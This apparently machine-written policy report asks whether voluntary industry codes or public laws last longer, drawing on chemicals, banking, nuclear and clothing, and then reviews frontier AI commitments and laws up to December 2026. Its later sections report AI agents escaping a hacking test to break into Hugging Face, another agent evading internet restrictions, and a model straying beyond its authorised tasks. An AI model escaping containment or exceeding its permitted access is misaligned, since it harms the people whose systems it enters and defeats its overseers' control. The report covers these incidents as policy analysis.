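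Forum shopping, the search for whichever legal system suits a company best, is a greater danger because it can undo a rule completely. Rules on sales are mostly safe from it, but a developer could escape rules on training or internal use if even one permissive country had enough chips and electricity. Other governments might not know what the developer had done there until the model appeared on their own markets.

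## Outside AI, do voluntary industry rules or public rules last longer?

Even a rule that companies cannot escape by moving abroad may not last, because whoever made it can weaken it, abandon it or stop enforcing it. An industry can usually drop its own rules more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, which suggests that public rules should last longer. But legislatures repeal laws, governments leave treaties, and a few industry schemes have lasted more than 35 years. AI companies' commitments and AI laws are too recent to settle the question, so the best evidence comes from older industries such as chemicals, banking, nuclear power and clothing.

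### Survival, strictness and compliance

A rule can last in one sense but not in another. It survives if it still formally exists, and it keeps its strictness if it still requires as much as it did at the start. Compliance lasts if the people and companies under the rule still obey it after conditions change.

The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, is still in force, but its members have fought many wars since. The US federal minimum wage has existed since 1938 and most employers obey it, but Congress has left it at $7.25 an hour since 2009. Prices have risen by about half since then, so its real value has fallen by about a third.

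Companies can also obey a rule almost perfectly because it requires so little. The International Food and Beverage Alliance, a group of multinational companies, made pledges about advertising to children, and monitors it paid found compliance above 90%. *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a report by the British bird conservation charity RSPB, explains why the pledges still achieved little. They typically counted a programme as children's television only if under-12s made up 35% to 50% of its audience, and the alliance's members sold a fairly small share of the world's packaged food.

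Behaviour sometimes outlasts the rule that caused it. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, found that after the programme closed, participants kept using some of the measures they had adopted to deal with pollution after producing it. But the programme may have drawn their attention away from better methods.

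### The chemical industry's code

Responsible Care, a code of conduct for American chemical companies, has survived since 1989. The industry had a bad reputation at the time, largely because a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association made the code a condition of membership.

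The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) noted that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. One board member described the association's approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the code.

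King and Lenox tested whether the code worked anyway, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. The scheme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

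Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were more confident that the scheme had not helped than that it had done harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report large reductions that they might have made without the scheme. King and Lenox also raised the possibility that the scheme had helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

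Self-selection makes these results hard to interpret. If companies joined because they found pollution difficult to reduce, their slow progress would be weak evidence about the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from New Jersey regulators might make Dow more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the scheme without directly making that plant cleaner. The method assumes that Dow does not copy cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

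On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a statistically similar plant outside the scheme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither this analysis nor the earlier version found that the code made members' plants cleaner on average. The earlier version, which had a smaller sample, found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution relative to output, but only in some of its calculations.

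The code seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method and found that participation improved safety. One possible reason is that members had more to gain from following the safety rules, even if nobody enforced them. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while few people notice a slow leak of solvent.

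Responsible Care later became stricter, and since 2005 participants have had to obtain certification from an independent auditor, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Outside criticism may have contributed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report crediting his research with Lenox as having played a direct role in improving the scheme. Responsible Care therefore survived and became stricter, and its mixed record on compliance did not endanger its existence.

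### Do other voluntary schemes do better?

Responsible Care could be an unusually weak scheme, but reviews of many schemes reached similar conclusions. Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled nine studies of American voluntary environmental programmes, including ones run by government agencies. Participants did not improve their environmental performance significantly more than non-participants.

For the RSPB report, McCarthy and Morling searched the web for schemes in any industry and found enough information to judge 161, more than half of them in the EU. They scored each scheme low, medium or high on whether it met its targets, how ambitious those targets were and what share of the industry took part. All three affect how much a scheme achieves. If half the firms in an industry promise to cut pollution by 20%, and four-fifths of those keep the promise, the industry's total falls by only 8%.

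| What McCarthy and Morling judged | Share of the 161 schemes with enough information | Low scores among those schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting targets | 91% | 64% |
| Ambition of targets | 30% | 78% |
| Share of industry taking part | 52% | 57% |

At least 82% of the schemes scored low on at least one of the three judgements. The true figure is probably higher, because only 16% of schemes had enough information for all three. McCarthy and Morling relied partly on industries' own reports, which probably flattered the schemes, but they worked for a charity that campaigns for environmental law, which may have biased them the other way. For most schemes, they could not tell what would have happened without the scheme, so one might have met its targets without changing anything, or missed them and still done some good.

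Averages also hide differences between well-run and badly run schemes. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve members' environmental and financial performance.

Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, suspected that the statistical methods were part of the problem. Researchers often model a company's decision to join a programme and then remove its influence from the results. This could also remove some of the programme's benefit, because the programme may work partly through that decision, for example if joining gives a manager an argument for spending money on cleaner equipment. This is a reasonable objection to a finding of no effect, though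 it is harder to see how such an error would make a real improvement look like the increase in pollution found among Responsible Care's members.

### The banks that promised net zero

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary group that any bank could leave at any time, lasted about four and a half years. Banks founded it in April 2021 with support from the UN Environment Programme, and AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) put its peak membership at nearly 150. Members promised to bring the emissions from their operations, loans and investments to net zero by 2050, in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*.

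Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. The politics changed when Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, and the largest American banks left within about two months. ESG Dive (2025) reported that Canadian banks followed. In Europe, HSBC, Barclays and UBS left later.

The remaining members first loosened the rules. The alliance's new guidance in April 2025 gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), and no longer required them to aim for 1.5°C. Banks kept leaving. On 27 August the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on replacing the organisation with published guidance, and the alliance paused its work in the meantime (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025). On 3 October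 it announced that members had agreed and that it would close immediately, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Banks can still follow the guidance, so the alliance's closure does not prove that they abandoned their promises. Later that month, *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), from the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, reported that banks had made "little progress or weakened action on climate change" and that 61% of the banks had no policy to encourage their most polluting clients to change. But it came out less than three weeks after the alliance closed, too soon to show the closure's effect.

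The alliance's members had little reason to stay once membership became a political liability. Nobody could fine a bank for leaving, and the banks that left could keep the same climate targets on their own websites. The antitrust allegations also made cooperation a legal risk. Frontier developers that agreed among themselves to delay their next models could face a similar accusation.

### Nuclear operators and clothing brands

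The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO inspects and grades every commercial plant. The grades are confidential, but INPO has shared them with the chief executives of all the utilities at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face peers who knew its grade. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

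Joseph Rees studied the institute for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* and concluded that it had greatly improved safety. As the title suggests, the utilities cared about one another's plants because, after Three Mile Island, they expected the public to blame all of them for the next accident, whoever caused it. In 1987 the NRC, the federal safety regulator, shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote so harshly about the plant's owner that its two top executives soon left.

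INPO's power depended partly on the NRC. King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They also quoted Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear power had other advantages over chemicals. For example, it had fewer companies, and they competed less because regulators set many of their prices.

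Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. Nobody can say how much of the drop INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that when almost every firm in an industry joins a scheme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with. INPO has survived and its members have kept participating, but its separate effect on safety is much less clear.

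Clothing brands began signing a five-year contract with two international union federations within weeks of the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people in April 2013. The contract, called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, eventually had more than 200 member brands and covered over 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published what they found. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

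Signing the accord was voluntary, but its terms were binding on the companies that signed. The unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision. They brought cases against two brands in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million. By the end of the decade, factories had fixed about 90% of the dangers that the first inspections found.

The accord was more vulnerable to opposition within Bangladesh. Factory owners disliked foreign inspectors, and the government and courts pressed the accord to leave. In 2020 it handed its inspections to a new council of factory owners, brands and unions. Brands and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021 and later extended the model to Pakistan. The enforceable contract has therefore survived, though its founders lost some control over the inspections.

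Legal enforcement may not explain the high rate of repairs. A rival group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, ran its own programme over the same five years. Its agreement gave unions no power to sue, yet it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Both groups worked under intense public attention after the disaster, and some factories were in both programmes. The rival programme closed at the end of 2018, while the accord's members renewed their agreement. The accord's contract may have mattered more for keeping brands committed after public attention faded.

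### The threat of regulation

Many companies accept voluntary rules because they expect the government to impose something worse otherwise. Suppose a law would cost each of ten firms $10 million, following a voluntary code costs each firm $6 million, and the government won't pass the law as long as seven firms follow the code. If exactly seven do, none of them wants to leave, because leaving would save it $6 million but bring in a law that costs it $10 million. The other three pay nothing. But if the firms come to believe that the chance of a law after one leaves is below 60%, the law's expected cost falls below $6 million, and each of the seven has a reason to leave.

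This simplified example follows the logic of a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger described. It explains how a voluntary scheme can work even when some companies ignore it, and why a change of government can undo the scheme without changing any of its rules.

Limited evidence from actual schemes fits this account. In the RSPB review, 34% of schemes that operated alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, had no low score on anything McCarthy and Morling could judge, compared with 8% of the others. But they had information about such pressures for only 39% of the schemes and grouped the rest with those that faced no pressure. They called the result indicative only. King's summary for the Tuck School of Business also lists outside pressure, from governments or campaign groups, as a feature that effective schemes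 share.

The threat of regulation can also lead an industry to adopt a weak code. If that code persuades legislators that they need not act, it may last a long time while achieving very little. The researcher Michael Givel used confidential documents from the chemical trade association to argue that Responsible Care was mainly a publicity effort to hold off regulation. On that view, the code's long survival partly reflects its success in preventing a law.

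### How long do public rules last?

A government that signs a treaty can usually leave it, but few do. Laurence Helfer (2005) counted about 1,500 withdrawals from around 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Many treaties have dozens of members, so this was a small fraction of the memberships that states could have ended. Some withdrawals did not reduce a country's commitments. For example, a country that ratifies a revised international labour convention often leaves the old version automatically. Helfer also thought that the right to leave could encourage states to join treaties, or to accept stricter ones.

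The organisations that states create to run their agreements are more fragile. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) found that more than a third of those founded since 1815 had ceased to exist by 2015. Julia Gray (2018) examined whether surviving international economic organisations were still active. About 52% were working towards their goals and 10% were essentially dead. She called the remaining 38% "zombies" because they still held meetings or employed staff but made little progress. Organisations that could attract good staff and had some freedom from their member governments were more likely to stay active.

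Rules can remain in force after the organisation that oversaw them closes. When the World Trade Organization replaced an earlier trade arrangement in 1995, it kept most of that arrangement's obligations. An active organisation can also oversee a treaty that its members ignore, so neither study directly measures how long international rules last.

Within countries, how long a law lasts without major changes depends on the political conditions under which it passed. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) measured how long landmark American laws lasted before Congress first made a major change to them. Laws passed under divided government, when the president's party did not control all of Congress, tended to change sooner. One explanation is that passing these laws required compromises between the parties, which left more people wanting to change them.

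Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked the federal domestic programmes that the United States created between 1971 and 2003, and challenged the belief that government programmes never end. Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme when the balance between the parties had changed greatly since the programme began. A programme that still exists in law may therefore have too little money to do its job.

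An executive order is easier to undo because a president can revoke a predecessor's order without asking Congress. Sharece Thrower (2017) studied orders issued since the 1930s and found that presidents were more likely to revoke those of predecessors they disagreed with politically. The same pattern appears with a similar kind of presidential directive, which denies American family-planning aid to foreign organisations that promote abortion. Ronald Reagan introduced the policy in 1984, and every president since then who took over from the other party has either ended it or brought it back.

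### Why the two records are hard to compare

Researchers have mostly studied voluntary rules by checking whether companies behaved better, and public rules by checking whether the rule, programme or organisation still existed. Comparing the two sets of findings would therefore mean comparing compliance with survival.

| Research | What it followed | Survival | Strictness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
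| King and Lenox; Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Chemical plants in and outside one scheme | No | No | Indirectly, through pollution |
| RSPB | 161 voluntary schemes | No | Ambition, but not how it changed | Yes |
| Helfer | Withdrawals from treaties | Of memberships | No | No |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | International organisations | Yes | No | No |
| Gray | International economic organisations | Yes | No | Only whether the organisation was active |
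| Maltzman and Shipan | Landmark US laws | Partly | Major changes, whether stricter or weaker | No |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | US federal programmes | Yes | Partly, through spending | No |
| Thrower | US executive orders | Yes | No | No |

Comparing the numbers would be misleading even if the researchers had measured the same thing. The organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study had up to 200 years in which to shut down, while the banking alliance had less than five. Most of the public rules in these studies also came from American politics or from relations between states, whereas the voluntary rules were mainly environmental. A rule's subject could affect how long it lasts, because a law against dumping waste faces different opponents from a programme that pays for school lunches.

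Companies and governments also choose which rules to accept. Heavily polluting firms joined Responsible Care to protect their reputations, which makes the scheme look less effective than it is. Treaties look more effective than they are because states often join those they already intend to follow. Legislators may also leave the easier problems to industry and make laws where voluntary action has failed. Public rules would then cover harder problems, so poor compliance with them would not show that an industry code would have done better.

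The end of a voluntary rule may not be a failure. An industry can abandon its code because a law has replaced it, as happened with carbon dioxide emissions from European cars.

### When a law replaced a promise

In 1998 Europe's carmakers promised to reduce the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The European Commission gave them a reason to promise by saying it would propose a law if they failed. In 2008 the average was about 154 grams. The EU passed the law the next year, with a target of 130 grams for 2015 and fines for companies that missed their individual targets. The industry reached 130 grams in 2013, two years early.

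The same companies made the same products under both rules, which removes many, but not all, of the problems of comparing, say, a banking alliance with a treaty. Fuel prices, a recession and national car taxes also influenced what people bought. Carmakers had more time to develop efficient engines before the law's deadline, and some of their work under the voluntary promise may have helped them meet it.

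The official emissions figures came from laboratory tests, and manufacturers became better at producing cars that did well in them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more in ordinary driving than in the tests in 2001, and about 40% more by 2015. The law therefore reduced reported emissions much more than actual emissions. It has survived and its targets have become much stricter, but in 2025 the EU let carmakers meet a one-year target as an average over three years.

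Enforcement gave the carmakers a stronger reason to meet a target, but the regulator still had to measure the right thing. INPO and the Bangladesh accord had inspectors who could examine the plant or building, and companies that ignored them could face consequences. Responsible Care had neither inspectors nor consequences in its early years. The presence of both is a better guide to compliance than whether a legislature or an industry made the rule.

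How long a rule lasts depends partly on how many people must agree to end it and how much a member loses by leaving. A bank could leave the climate alliance by itself and lose almost nothing. A clothing brand had to wait until its contract expired, and a nuclear utility that left INPO would have had trouble with its insurer and its regulator. Repealing an American law takes both houses of Congress and usually the president, which gives statutes an advantage over most industry codes. Other public rules may lack this advantage. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and his successors have since taken the country out, back in and out again.

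## Which commitments and laws on frontier AI have lasted since 2023?

Almost all the rules made specifically for frontier AI date from 2023 or later. Most still exist in some form, but developers have loosened several of their own commitments, and legislators weakened some laws before they took effect. The table lists the main rules, with company commitments first.

| Rule | Form | Adopted | Later changes | In force in early December 2026? |
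|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's promise not to build AI for weapons | Company pledge | June 2018 | Google dropped it in February 2025 | No |
| White House pledges | Company pledges to a government | July 2023 | Nine more companies joined by July 2024 | Yes, but nobody monitors them |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Company pledge | September 2023 | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | December 2023 | OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025 | Yes, in a weaker form |
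| Seoul commitments | Company pledges to governments | May 2024 | Four more companies joined | Yes, though several signatories missed the main deadline |
| White House accord | Company pledges to a government | September 2026 | The signatories agreed deadlines in December 2026 | Yes |
| US executive order on AI | Executive order | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Statute | 2024 | None; enforcement powers began on schedule in August 2026 | Yes, since August 2025 |
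| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk uses | Statute | 2024 | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | Not until December 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 | Bill | Passed in August 2024 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | No, never |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | September 2025 | None | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statute | December 2025 | Legislators narrowed it in early 2026 | Not until January 2027 |

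### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. They agreed, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

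Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises. The team divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests based on the original wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every test and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

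The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and none passed all three tests. The paper gives two averages for this category, 17% and 22.9%, but only the first fits the individual scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let a federal institute examine their models.

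Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically. Some of the low scores may be too harsh, because the companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight subjects. A company that scored zero on security could have kept its measures secret. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the pledges. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

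In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was legally binding on federal agencies, but left the companies' unenforceable pledges in place. The survival of these pledges is weak evidence that companies still keep them, because a company that had stopped keeping one would have had no reason to withdraw from it publicly.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Four more companies signed later.

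Most of the leading American developers met the Paris summit deadline for publishing a framework, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published theirs before they signed the Seoul commitments. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and published it in August 2025. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in late 2025, all of them Seoul signatories. The signatories missing from its count included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

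It is harder to say whether companies have followed their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments did not name anyone to settle such a dispute. They also let each company define intolerable risk for itself, so a company could keep its promise by setting a limit that its models were unlikely to reach.

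### Promises that companies loosened

Three of the best-known changes to company promises involved competition. In one of them, in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. It can now adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

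Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025. In a blog post, two senior executives pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The promise lasted more than six years, longer than any other AI rule in the table.

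Anthropic's promise to pause was the most ambitious of the three. In September 2023, the company adopted a policy of stopping the training of more powerful models if their dangerous abilities outgrew its safety measures. It replaced this policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while others carried on would help nobody. The new policy added regular public reports on risk.

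The change took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic over military use, though no public evidence connects the two. Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite the expected loss of revenue. A company willing to lose a lot of revenue to keep one promise may still abandon another if keeping it would mean falling behind in AI development.

Kaplan reasonably argues that if one careful developer stops and its competitors do not, dangerous models may arrive just as soon, and the careful developer will have less influence over them. But every developer can make the same argument, including those whose models created the danger, so a promise with an exception for competition gives the least protection when competition is strongest.

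### The pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless stopped some of their work a few months later. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) escaped from a test of their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

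OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused a type of training that prepares its newest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks during internal tests. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

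These pauses are the best evidence that developers will sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI shelved the release while its competitors continued to launch models. At least one pause also fits a written commitment, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger protection during development for models at its highest risk level. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached that level in hacking, so it stopped internal work that did not meet stricter controls.

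Nobody has published the cost of the pauses, but OpenAI disclosed the cost of its review of past incidents, which involved about 50 petabytes of data and could take months. According to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026), the review was using about 7,000 AI chips and costing more than $500,000 a day. At $500,000 a day, a year would cost about $180 million, less than 0.2% of the $110 billion of investment OpenAI announced in February 2026. Delaying a new flagship model probably costs much more, since customers can switch to a competitor's model in the meantime.

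The pauses are still weak evidence of whether a developer would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused any harm. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems and regulators were asking questions, which gave the company legal and commercial reasons to stop whether or not it had promised to. Anthropic paused some of its work about six months after removing its promise to pause, so its conduct seems to have depended more on recent events than on what its policy required.

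### The White House accord

The incidents also led President Trump, OpenAI's president, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to four layers of oversight. It would monitor what its models could do and prevent them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge.

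Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, although both companies had made the 2023 pledges. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify how to test the models. Two companies could therefore hire auditors with very different standards, and both could claim to have complied.

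On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on a timetable, CNA reported. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will monitor whether its models enter other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have held a meeting of its board committee.

The dates address one fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 pledges, which were too vague to say with confidence whether a company had kept them. Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But Wang and colleagues also recommended that companies publish evidence of what they had done, and the accord's known terms do not require them to publish the auditor's findings. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, has since resigned as its chief executive, but the company's promise has at least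 survived his departure, because Nvidia still took part in the December meeting.

### An order that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden's executive order on AI was one of the first public rules in the table and the shortest-lived. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and it included reporting duties for developers. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it before the presidential election. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

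Some of the work that began under Biden survived. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept its voluntary tests of models. Trump's order of June 2026 built on those tests. Developers kept cooperating with the government after the reporting requirement ended because both sides found the cooperation useful.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

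California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill divided California's Democrats. Eight of the state's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening against it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it focused on the size of models rather than on how people used them.

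The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, followed it with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, report before releasing a new model, and send the state regular assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also protects employees who report dangers.

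The outside audits proposed in SB 1047 did not become law. Wiener said in February 2026 that they might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had also weakened the safety and liability provisions of SB 53.

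SB 53 mostly requires companies to keep promises they wrote themselves. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The developer can also change the plan. The law had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and did not prevent this.

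### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

California had not publicly announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The first known allegation came in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high risk for hacking. The group said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not shown it had them.

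OpenAI disputed this reading. It accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The dispute shows that a plan a company has written for itself can be hard to enforce, because unclear wording makes a violation harder to prove.

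State officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho. The law covers loss of control over a model when it causes death or injury, and some other events linked to catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that clearly raised the risk of serious harm, which would at least arguably have included the attack. Wiener said after the attack that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

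OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. In November the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). A serious incident can therefore make a law stricter as well as expose its gaps. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what to do with the recommendations.

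Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older laws instead. He opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October, and sued on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Bonta claimed that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a category in California's civil code since 1872. He also sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

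In the second claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court agrees, a company could be punished for breaking a safety promise that no AI law required it to make. Developers might then keep their promises more carefully, but they might also make fewer and vaguer ones.

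OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. The company had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* distinguished that figure from confirmed cyberattacks. California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 of those cases as one violation each, a defendant would owe at most $200,000, less than OpenAI spends on its incident review in half a day. Bonta has also asked for an order changing how the company tests its models and for any profits it made through unfair practices, and both could cost far more. No court has ruled on any of this.

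The Federal Trade Commission is also using its general consumer protection powers to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* called this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents, and reported that 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general were also seeking information from OpenAI. So far, laws that don't mention AI have put more legal pressure on frontier developers over these incidents than California's frontier AI law has.

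### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act has not yet faced a similar test, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, brought the law much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois legislators have taken up their own bill, SB 315.

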